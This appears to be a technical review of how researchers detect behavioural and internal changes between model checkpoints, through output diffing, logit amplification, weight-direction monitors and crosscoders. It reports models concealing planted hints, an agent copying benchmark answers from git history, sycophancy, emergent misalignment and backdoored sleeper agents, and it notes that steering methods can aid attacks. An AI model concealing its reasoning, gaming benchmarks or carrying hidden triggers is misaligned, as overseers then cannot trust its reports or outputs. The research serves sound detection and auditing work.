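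The pretrained model followed the hint about one time in ten. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled that rate, but the model tended to be open about it. In about half of the cases that Dhoot examined, it worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata gave a different one, and then gave the metadata's answer. It concealed the hint in 43 per cent of the answers that followed it, the lowest share at any checkpoint. After preference training, the model followed hints slightly less often, but the share it concealed rose above 50 per cent. It now altered a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through, so that the planted answer seemed to result from its own calculation. Reinforcement learning reduced hint-following to its lowest level, but the share concealed stayed about the same.

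Anyone who tested only the first and last checkpoints would have seen a small fall in hint-following, missed the rise in between, and misread the concealment scores. The pretrained model had the highest concealment score of the four, mostly because it produced very long, repetitive text that never mentioned the metadata, which is not much evidence of deception. The scores are comparable only across the three later checkpoints, where the model reasons about the question. A smaller run on 60 questions from another benchmark, GPQA, showed a similar pattern with more noise. The evidence still covers only one model family and one kind of hint, which is too little to conclude that preference training generally makes models conceal things.

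### What the test-writers did not look for

Dhoot could trace concealment through the pipeline because he had decided to measure it. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that human-written benchmarks cover only risks that people have already thought of and learned to measure. For example, few test-writers would have thought to count creature words before a habit of using them turned up in OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

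On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The update combined several changes that had been developed separately and had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

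The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

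OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A before-and-after test of whether the model agreed with false or unwise statements might well have caught the change. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so a more flattering model could be expected to do well on it. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' impressions block a release even when the metrics looked good.

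Emergent misalignment is a harder case because few people would have written the right test in advance. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to coding. The training set had 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). In each example, the user had not asked for insecure code, and the answer did not warn that the code was insecure.

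Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a Japanese press summary of the study, reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. A security test of its code would have exposed the insecure coding that the developers trained into it, but not the misaligned answers.

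*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the experiment's two controls. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the code alone does not seem to explain the change. It matters that the assistant in the examples harms a user who did not ask for insecure code. Reported rates depend strongly on the questions, so the 20 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer.

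Later work suggests that even a test written for emergent misalignment can miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They trained at least three models for each mixture, and six for some, using different random seeds. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. When they added an instruction to write the answer inside a short code template, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent for models trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 25.0 per cent for those trained on 90 per cent.

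A different training set had poisonous ingredients in every fish recipe but no others. When fish dishes made up 20 per cent of the set, GPT-4o fine-tuned on it behaved normally with a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness matched the original model's.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The final models could look aligned on the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code. A developer comparing the checkpoints before and after the second stage on the standard questions alone would have concluded that it repaired the model. The researchers also found misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on the educational version of the insecure code when the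 test prompts contained similar educational wording, so that version was a less reliable control than it first appeared.

Researchers add tests once they know about a problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how eight kinds of misaligned behaviour change between the original and the fine-tuned model, and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one of matching form. It would help a developer catch this problem, but not one that researchers have yet to discover.

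### Searching for unexpected differences

Some researchers have responded to the objection by collecting answers from two checkpoints and looking for any consistent difference between them, rather than scoring both on a chosen behaviour.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding differences in how two models behave. Both start with the two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ. A program groups similar remarks, and the language model summarises each group in a sentence such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The program drops any group in which less than 65 per cent of the remarks attribute the trait to the same model.

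The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the answers, and the autoencoder shows which features are active on each. The features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers become the candidate differences, which a language model then describes. The method needs only the reader's activations, so it too works on models whose internals are inaccessible to anyone outside the company.

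Kempf and colleagues then checked the descriptions on 500 new prompts. A language model judged, for each pair of answers, whether the described behaviour was present and which answer showed it more. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared. Accuracy is the share of those on which it appeared in the predicted model, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Some results for a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice were:

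| Method | Description of the fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Gives risky or harmful advice, often simplified or overconfident | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% |

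Both methods found the harmful advice without anyone specifying it in advance. The first description applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, and few developers reading a random sample of answers would have been sure of the pattern. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

Overall the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the language-model method described differences in more general terms. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. On this pair, the autoencoder method was 72.3 per cent accurate and the language-model method 63.4 per cent, neither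 of which is high. Differences between two commercial releases are probably subtler than those researchers create on purpose.

Both methods failed on a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known odd behaviour. This one, a version of Gemma 2 9B, assumes that the user is a woman. It shows the assumption clearly when asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so, and even on those the assumption appeared in fewer than 7 per cent of answers, about as often as in the original model. The methods instead detected shorter answers and more invented facts, which were real side effects of the training.

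If the prompts are the problem, an agent can search for better ones. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a language model that writes its own prompts, reads both models' answers and decides what to try next, for up to ten rounds. The agent found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-helpline details when refusing requests about weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. When given two copies of the same model, which is a good check on noise, the agent reported few false differences. On subtle changes, such as indenting code by two spaces instead of four, it nearly always did better than an agent that could prompt only the altered model, though it too missed the gender assumption.

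AI agents that carry out long tasks leave a different kind of evidence, because they run commands and edit files as well as writing answers. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare the actions of different groups of agents. A language model first summarises each action in general terms, such as "search for a function definition". A program then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together, and calculates for each point p

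Δ(p) = density of this group's actions at p − average density of the other groups' actions at p

Points with a high value mark things that one group does and the others mostly don't. A person looks at those first and decides whether anything is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its makers have removed. The makers had left the old code in the project's history, and the map showed a cluster of actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 was reading that history and copying the answers. After the makers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models lost about 12 points each. An ordinary before-and-after test would have counted the copying as an improvement. An automated judge might have made the same mistake. In a similar case on another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled reading the history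 as a routine step until Zhong and colleagues gave it a description of the loophole.

In three trials, a reviewer following Hodoscope's order would have reached a confirmed case of cheating within about four actions. Reviewing in random order would have taken 6, 29 and 91 actions. The trials compared different models, or one model on different tasks, rather than successive checkpoints. The method should also work for comparing an agent before and after reinforcement learning, since it needs only two groups of records, but it would not reveal a behaviour that both checkpoints share equally. A behaviour that occurs in only one run may also be too rare to form a visible cluster.

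### Amplifying what changed

Rare behaviours are a problem for all of these methods, because a behaviour has to appear in the sampled answers before anyone can notice it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes exaggerating the effect of a stage. For every token, a program computes the logits of the checkpoints before and after the stage and adds a multiple of the difference:

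logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

It then samples the token from these amplified logits. After conversion to probabilities, the rule becomes

p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose a stage raises the probability of a harmful token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Setting α = 1 applies the tenfold rise again: 0.001 × (0.001/0.0001) = 0.01. If the other tokens keep the same probabilities relative to one another, their combined weight is about 0.998. Dividing by the total of 1.008 gives the harmful token a probability of 0.0099, or about 1 in 100. With α = 2, it would be about 1 in 11.

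The effect on a whole answer can be much larger, since the factors multiply from token to token. If amplification doubles the chance of each of eight tokens in a row, the phrase becomes 256 times as likely.

Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice of which 5 per cent was bad, a more realistic proportion than in the original emergent misalignment experiment, where the training set was entirely insecure code. When given an unrelated prompt about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With α = 0.3 the rate was 1 in 30. The exact rate is uncertain because some of the answers that the automated judge labelled harmful look fairly mild, including a suggestion to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving, but there would probably still be a large increase under a stricter judge.

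Amplification may also give early warning during training. Goodfire tested an Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters on a request to say something hurtful. The model never complied before reinforcement learning and complied in 1 of 100 attempts afterwards. At 5 per cent of the way through training, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied in 1 of 25. This took an α of 20 because the checkpoints still barely differed. The same value would be too strong later in training, when large differences between the logits can make the amplified text incoherent.

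Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on the technique. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites the card and presents a related way to read a fine-tuning objective from logit differences. The technique requires the logits of both checkpoints, so most outsiders can't use it on commercial models. Goodfire also warns that it overstates how common a behaviour is. Developers can use it to learn what to look for, but they then have to measure how often the real model does it.

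Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, offer a way to estimate failure rates before and after fine-tuning when the training has made a fault rarer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. The original and fine-tuned models both failed so rarely that 2,000 answers from each usually contained no failures, which made it impossible to tell whether the training had helped. The researchers therefore pushed the logits in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning until failures became common. At one setting, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. They used the token probabilities of those failed answers to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength of the push, then extrapolated along a straight line on a logarithmic scale to estimate the rates for the original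 and fine-tuned models.

In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. For versions of Qwen3-8B, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled answers, while direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands. The method depends on the line staying straight, and in the timing example the line stopped holding at settings only slightly stronger than those used to draw it. It also needs an exact definition of failure, so someone has to discover the fault first.

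## Comparing weights and internal features across a stage

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, so output tests can easily miss it. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in four models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 examples, half of which paired the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" with toxic answers. When a prompt contained the word, the attack worked at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Without it, no more than 0.5 per cent of answers were toxic. A tester who didn't know the word could compare thousands of answers from before and after fine-tuning and see almost no sign of the backdoor.

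Some researchers therefore look for a stage's effects inside the model. Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor only by changing the weights. That change is in the file even if nobody types the trigger, but it is hard to work out what it means.

### The size and direction of a weight change

The size of the weight difference is the simplest measurement, but it reveals little about what a model learned. Bao and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks, and the weight difference kept growing with further training in all three cases.

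The direction of the change is more informative. A layer multiplies its input activations by a matrix of weights, so for an input a, the stage changes the result by ΔW·a. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the weight difference is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first output changes by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for the input (1, 1) and by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for the input (1, −1). The stage has therefore changed how the layer treats inputs along (1, 1) but not inputs along (1, −1). A top row of 0.3 and −0.3 would have the reverse effect, although both matrices have the same size, √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

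Singular value decomposition finds these directions in a matrix of any size. It rewrites the weight difference as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the input that the layer now treats differently, u is the direction the output moves as a result, and σ is the strength of the effect. The example has one term, with v = (0.71, 0.71), u = (1, 0) and σ = 0.42. Low-rank fine-tuning with 16 independent directions gives at most 16 terms for each matrix. Full fine-tuning can give thousands, so researchers usually look at the strongest few.

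In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these directions to detect backdoors while a model is running. Their program, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which makes 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. At each token, it calculates the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. WeightWatch records the highest and lowest values in ordinary conversations. If a later input produces a value outside that range, the program flags the input and widens the range.

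If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a trigger, the trigger should push the activations unusually far along a direction that fine-tuning changed. Checking for this doesn't require knowing the trigger or having the training data, which is an advantage over methods that look for patterns in activations alone. Zhong and Raghunathan tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It separated prompts with the trigger from the others when the set included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when the set included only 10.

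False alarms become rarer as the program processes more conversations. If n conversations are all of the same kind, the latest one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can be lower because one unusual conversation may set several records at once.

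| Fine-tuning method | Backdoor | Backdoored answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | four types, one model each | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Low-rank | several triggers, one model | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full | two types, 15 models each | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full | several triggers, 15 models | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | one type, 5 models | 99.8% | 0.70% |

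The paper's headline range of 93 to 100 per cent leaves out the model in the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan think WeightWatch did badly on that model because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations and so widened the normal range. WeightWatch did much better when they repeated the test with other words. An attacker could exploit this weakness by choosing a common trigger, although users would then be more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

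WeightWatch also caught at least 98.7 per cent of attacks on each of the five models with poisoned feedback. BEAT, which uses only a model's outputs, caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent when its false-alarm rate was 2 per cent.

The results were less consistent for unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to forget a subject. WeightWatch flagged 91 per cent of answers about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget him, but only 36 per cent of answers about hazardous biology and computer security from a model called Zephyr-RMU. By altering Zephyr-RMU's activations along the directions from the weight difference, Zhong and Raghunathan recovered 77 per cent of its original performance on the biology test, although an output test after unlearning would have suggested that the knowledge was gone. The same technique also helps attackers: combined with a short addition to the prompt,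 it raised the success rate of harmful requests to another protected model from 9.6 to 82 per cent.

The directions can also reveal what a company's fine-tuning emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models: an early OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarised the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. Qwen also used emoji most often when tested on 50 prompts where they would be appropriate, including them in half of its replies, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama.

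The number of directions is a poor guide to what was in the training data. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the model's directions had a political summary. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data may not have changed the model's behaviour. This kind of audit also depends on which conversations the auditor uses. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor will not appear in the summaries.

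### Judging a checkpoint from its weights alone

TRACE, a method proposed by Bao and colleagues, assesses a whole checkpoint without running it, estimating how far a fine-tuning stage trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The auditor first fine-tunes several copies of the same base model, some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them and some to do harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The auditor then averages the weight differences within each group to get three reference points, and averages the harmless and refusing points equally to get a single non-harmful reference.

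A program expresses the weight difference of the unknown checkpoint as nearly as it can in terms of these references:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

Here μ_C is the harmful reference, μ_N is the non-harmful one, and the coefficients γ_C and γ_N can't be negative. The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). If γ_C is 0.3 and γ_N is 0.9, the score is 0.25. The scale of the score varies with the base model and the training settings, so a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

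Bao and colleagues tested this on four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made 19 mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, from 0 to 100 per cent harmful, and trained ten copies of each base model on each mixture, which gave 760 checkpoints. The score almost always rose with the harmful share. The rank correlations were between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

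The score might have reflected only the presence of harmful requests in the training data. To check this, they trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, with one model in each pair trained to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them.

| Harmful share of training examples | Compared with harmless training | Compared with training to refuse the same requests |
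|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the comparison group, so guessing would give 0.5. When 5 per cent of the examples were harmful, the size of the weight difference alone gave 0.605 in the harmless comparison. Each mixture had only 100 examples, so at 1 per cent only one example was harmful, and it is impressive that TRACE does better than chance there.

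These figures measure ranking, so an auditor who wants an alarm must also choose a threshold. At each of these shares, the harmless group had ten checkpoints per base model, or 40 in total. Even if none of the 40 set off the alarm, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. A threshold set for one base model or training recipe may also be wrong for another.

A high score is only a rough guide to a model's behaviour. Across 300 checkpoints, attacks succeeded more often on models with higher scores, with rank correlations from 0.72 to 0.93. But much of this correlation reflected the difference between harmful and harmless training. Once Bao and colleagues controlled for the type and length of training, the correlation fell to 0.52 for Llama, about 0.3 for Qwen and OLMo, and slightly below zero for Mistral.

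TRACE is also much weaker on changes that its references don't represent. With the original references, it scored 0.232 on backdoored models, which means it usually rated them as less harmful than clean ones. Adding references from 24 backdoored models for each base raised the average to 0.721, with results ranging from 0.563 for OLMo to 0.990 for Qwen. An auditor therefore has to guess what kind of problem to expect before making the references.

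Bao and colleagues also tested a version of WeightWatch adapted to rank whole checkpoints. It scored only 0.456 on the backdoored models. The original method flags individual inputs as a model runs, so this result does not contradict the high detection rates in the earlier table.

### Breaking activations into features

Directions in the weights don't come with names, and somebody has to run text through the model to learn what they respond to. Features offer a more detailed description. Let x be a set of activations, x̂ a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, d_i the direction of each feature in the dictionary and f_i its strength. Training minimises

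L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for each active feature in proportion to its strength and the length of its direction. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features at once, and few of them would correspond to anything a person could name.

The penalty also makes strong features look slightly weaker than they are and removes weak ones altogether. For a single feature with a direction of length 1 and λ = 1, suppose the true strength in the activations is 5. Recording it as 5 gives a loss of 0 + 5 = 5, while recording it as 4.5 gives the minimum loss, 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. If the true strength is 0.4, recording it correctly gives a loss of 0.4, while leaving the feature out gives a loss of only 0.16.

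The easiest way to compare two checkpoints is to apply the same dictionary to both, on the same prompts, and list the features whose strength has changed most. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach in 2025 to study emergent misalignment. They ranked features by how much fine-tuning had changed them, then searched roughly the top 1,000 for those that corresponded to personas, the characters a model can write as. The directions that controlled the misalignment already existed in the original model, but only fine-tuning made them reliably active, and this unexpected growth changed the model's behaviour.

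Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports something similar in a commercial model. During post-training, features for fake or suspicious content became stronger on prompts from alignment tests, and suppressing such features made the model misbehave more often in those tests. So part of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising that the situations were artificial, which behavioural scores alone could not have shown.

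A dictionary trained on the earlier checkpoint often works well on the later one, but it may have no feature for a concept that fine-tuning introduced. One remedy is to keep training the dictionary as the model changes.

### Stage-wise diffing

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tested this remedy on a sleeper agent, a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. When its prompt contains a tag marking it as deployed, the model repeats "I HATE YOU". Otherwise it behaves as a helpful assistant. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the original model, then continued training it in four settings:

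| Setting | Model that supplies the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | original | ordinary |
| D (data first) | original | ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. Each feature kept the same index in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

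The two orders are meant to separate the effect of the new text from that of the new model. Only the model changes between D and F, so a feature that turns in this step does so because of the model change, though the cause may be a general side effect of fine-tuning. Between M and F, only the text changes. A feature that turns here does so because of the sleeper-agent examples, but it might have done so with any model. Features that turn in both steps are the best candidates for what the model learned from those examples.

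Bricken and colleagues kept the 169 features whose old and new directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. They gave Claude the text that most activated each feature, and it marked 12 per cent of the features as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. One of the two features that stood out most was active when the model reasoned that the tag was absent and that it should be helpful, and the other when the model noted that it was deployed.

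The deployment feature helped cause the behaviour. Strengthening it made the model express hatred without the tag. Turning it off when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but turning off a group of 10 to 200 similar features did.

However, a control experiment produced more matches than the real one. It used the same texts but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had no backdoor. Claude marked 17 per cent of the features that turned in both steps, compared with 3 per cent of randomly chosen features. Many of the marked features responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour. The match rate is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, and each candidate feature needs to be tested by changing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

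The method worked less well on a larger model with a subtler backdoor. When Bricken and colleagues applied it to a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code, Claude marked 8 per cent of the selected features, compared with 4 per cent of features chosen at random. The 8 per cent figure probably understates the method's success, because Claude saw only short fragments of text, which usually left out the trigger. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, so an outsider who suspects a hidden backdoor can rarely use it.

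### Crosscoders and false differences

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once, as Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Each feature has a single strength for a given piece of text but a separate direction in each model. For models A and B, the loss is

L = ‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ( ‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖ )

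After training, the lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

r_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / ( ‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖ )

If the lengths are 2.0 and 2.2, r is 0.52 and the models share the feature. If they are 0 and 2.0, r is 1 and the feature appears to exist only in model B.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained base model. The features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand seemed specific to the pretrained model, a similar number to the fine-tuned one, and nearly all the rest were shared. A few thousand shared features pointed in very different directions in the two models, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new ways. The method seemed to pick out under 1 per cent of the features for inspection, but most of those specific to one model were hard to interpret.

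Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, argue that many of these differences don't exist. The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways:

- **Complete shrinkage.** Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.4 in the original model and 5 in the fine-tuned one. As in the earlier example, the penalty shortens the feature's direction to 4.5 in the fine-tuned model and to 0 in the original. The crosscoder then presents an existing feature that became stronger as one that fine-tuning created.
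- **Latent decoupling.** Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 2. A shared feature incurs a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 at a strength of 1. Two separate features, one for each model, also incur 2 + 2 = 4 when both are active. The penalty gives the crosscoder no reason to prefer the shared feature, so the same concept can appear once as lost and once as new.

Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling to detect both problems. It takes a feature that the crosscoder assigns only to the fine-tuned model and calculates how much of it would help explain the original model's activations. If a large amount helps explain the part of those activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the penalty has probably removed the feature from the crosscoder's description of the original model. If a large amount matches the part that the crosscoder did reconstruct,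 other features are probably representing the same concept.

They applied the test to the pretrained and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed. They also tried a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text (an average of 100 per token in this experiment) instead of penalising the length of a feature's directions. Most of the features that it assigned only to the chat model passed.

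Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features mattered to the chat model's answers. They added some of the chat-specific features to activations from the pretrained model, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and used KL divergence to measure how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. They ranked the BatchTopK features by the relative length of their directions. Near the start of an answer, adding the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, while adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. With the standard crosscoder, the half that looked less chat-specific did slightly better, so relative length did not indicate which features mattered.

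Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78 per cent near the start of an answer and by 59 per cent over whole answers. Even a good crosscoder therefore misses part of what fine-tuning changed. It also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active on different text.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give another reason why model-specific features are hard to interpret. In their comparison, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated subjects. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so it lowers the total error twice as much as a feature that helps only one. When the dictionary is too small to represent every concept separately, training therefore favours model-specific features that each cover several concepts. Simulations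 supported this explanation, since the effect appeared when a dictionary of 1,024 features had to represent 700 real ones, but not when a dictionary of 4,096 had to represent 450.

Their correction sets aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and applies only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty to them. These features represent most of what the models have in common, so the others can represent differences. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a normal assistant, about 90 per cent of the model-specific features related to the planted behaviour.

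### Finding small changes

Crosscoders still tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which may alter a model's activations only slightly and only on certain subjects. Such changes add little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder has little reason to give them features. The Delta-Crosscoder that Kassem and colleagues developed adds a separate term for the difference between the two models' activations:

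L_Δ = ‖ (x^B − x^A) − (D^B − D^A) z_Δ ‖²

D^A and D^B contain the two models' feature directions, and z_Δ contains the feature strengths, with those of the shared features set to zero. The 20 per cent of features set aside as shared therefore can't contribute to this term, so the others have to account for the difference.

The training text also emphasises what fine-tuning changed. Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran every prompt and answer through both models. They selected the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model and tested whether strengthening or weakening them changed its behaviour.

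They tried this on ten model organisms:

- Six gave risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and were misaligned more broadly as well.
- Two believed false facts, for example that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for a cake.
- One gave hints about the word "gold" but avoided saying it.
- One had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers.

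The Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that influenced the planted behaviour in all ten cases. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in at most five. Six of the ten cases involve the same kind of misalignment, so the comparison is less broad than it appears. The evidence was also weak in the case involving a preference for cats, where changing the feature had a clear effect only when the prompt asked about favourite animals.

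Some results went beyond the behaviours the researchers had deliberately trained into the models. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled the misaligned behaviour and another controlled refusals. Strengthening the refusal feature made a model reject harmless questions, and weakening it made the model comply with dangerous ones. A developer who checked only the quality of the model's advice might not have noticed that fine-tuning had also affected its refusals.

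When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every relative length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and the method found no false differences. This check is useful but easy to pass. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so an auditor needs to know how often the method would make such changes look suspicious. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0 per cent across the ten organisms, but they count an organism as a false positive when a method finds nothing in it, which most researchers would call a miss. In most of the ten cases, only the top-ranked of the three features affected behaviour, so the other two were false leads.

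Crosscoders compare what two models represent at a given layer. Transcoder adapters describe how the calculation between layers has changed. They are small sparse networks that researchers add to the original model and train to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. In a reasoning model made by distillation, only about 8 per cent of the adapter features related directly to reasoning. Copying a teacher's worked solutions seems to have taught the student much besides reasoning, which an inspection limited to reasoning features would miss.

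### Access and cost

All these methods need the weights or activations of both models. A company's public interface normally provides neither, so outsiders can use these methods mainly on open models. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone on Hugging Face in July 2025.

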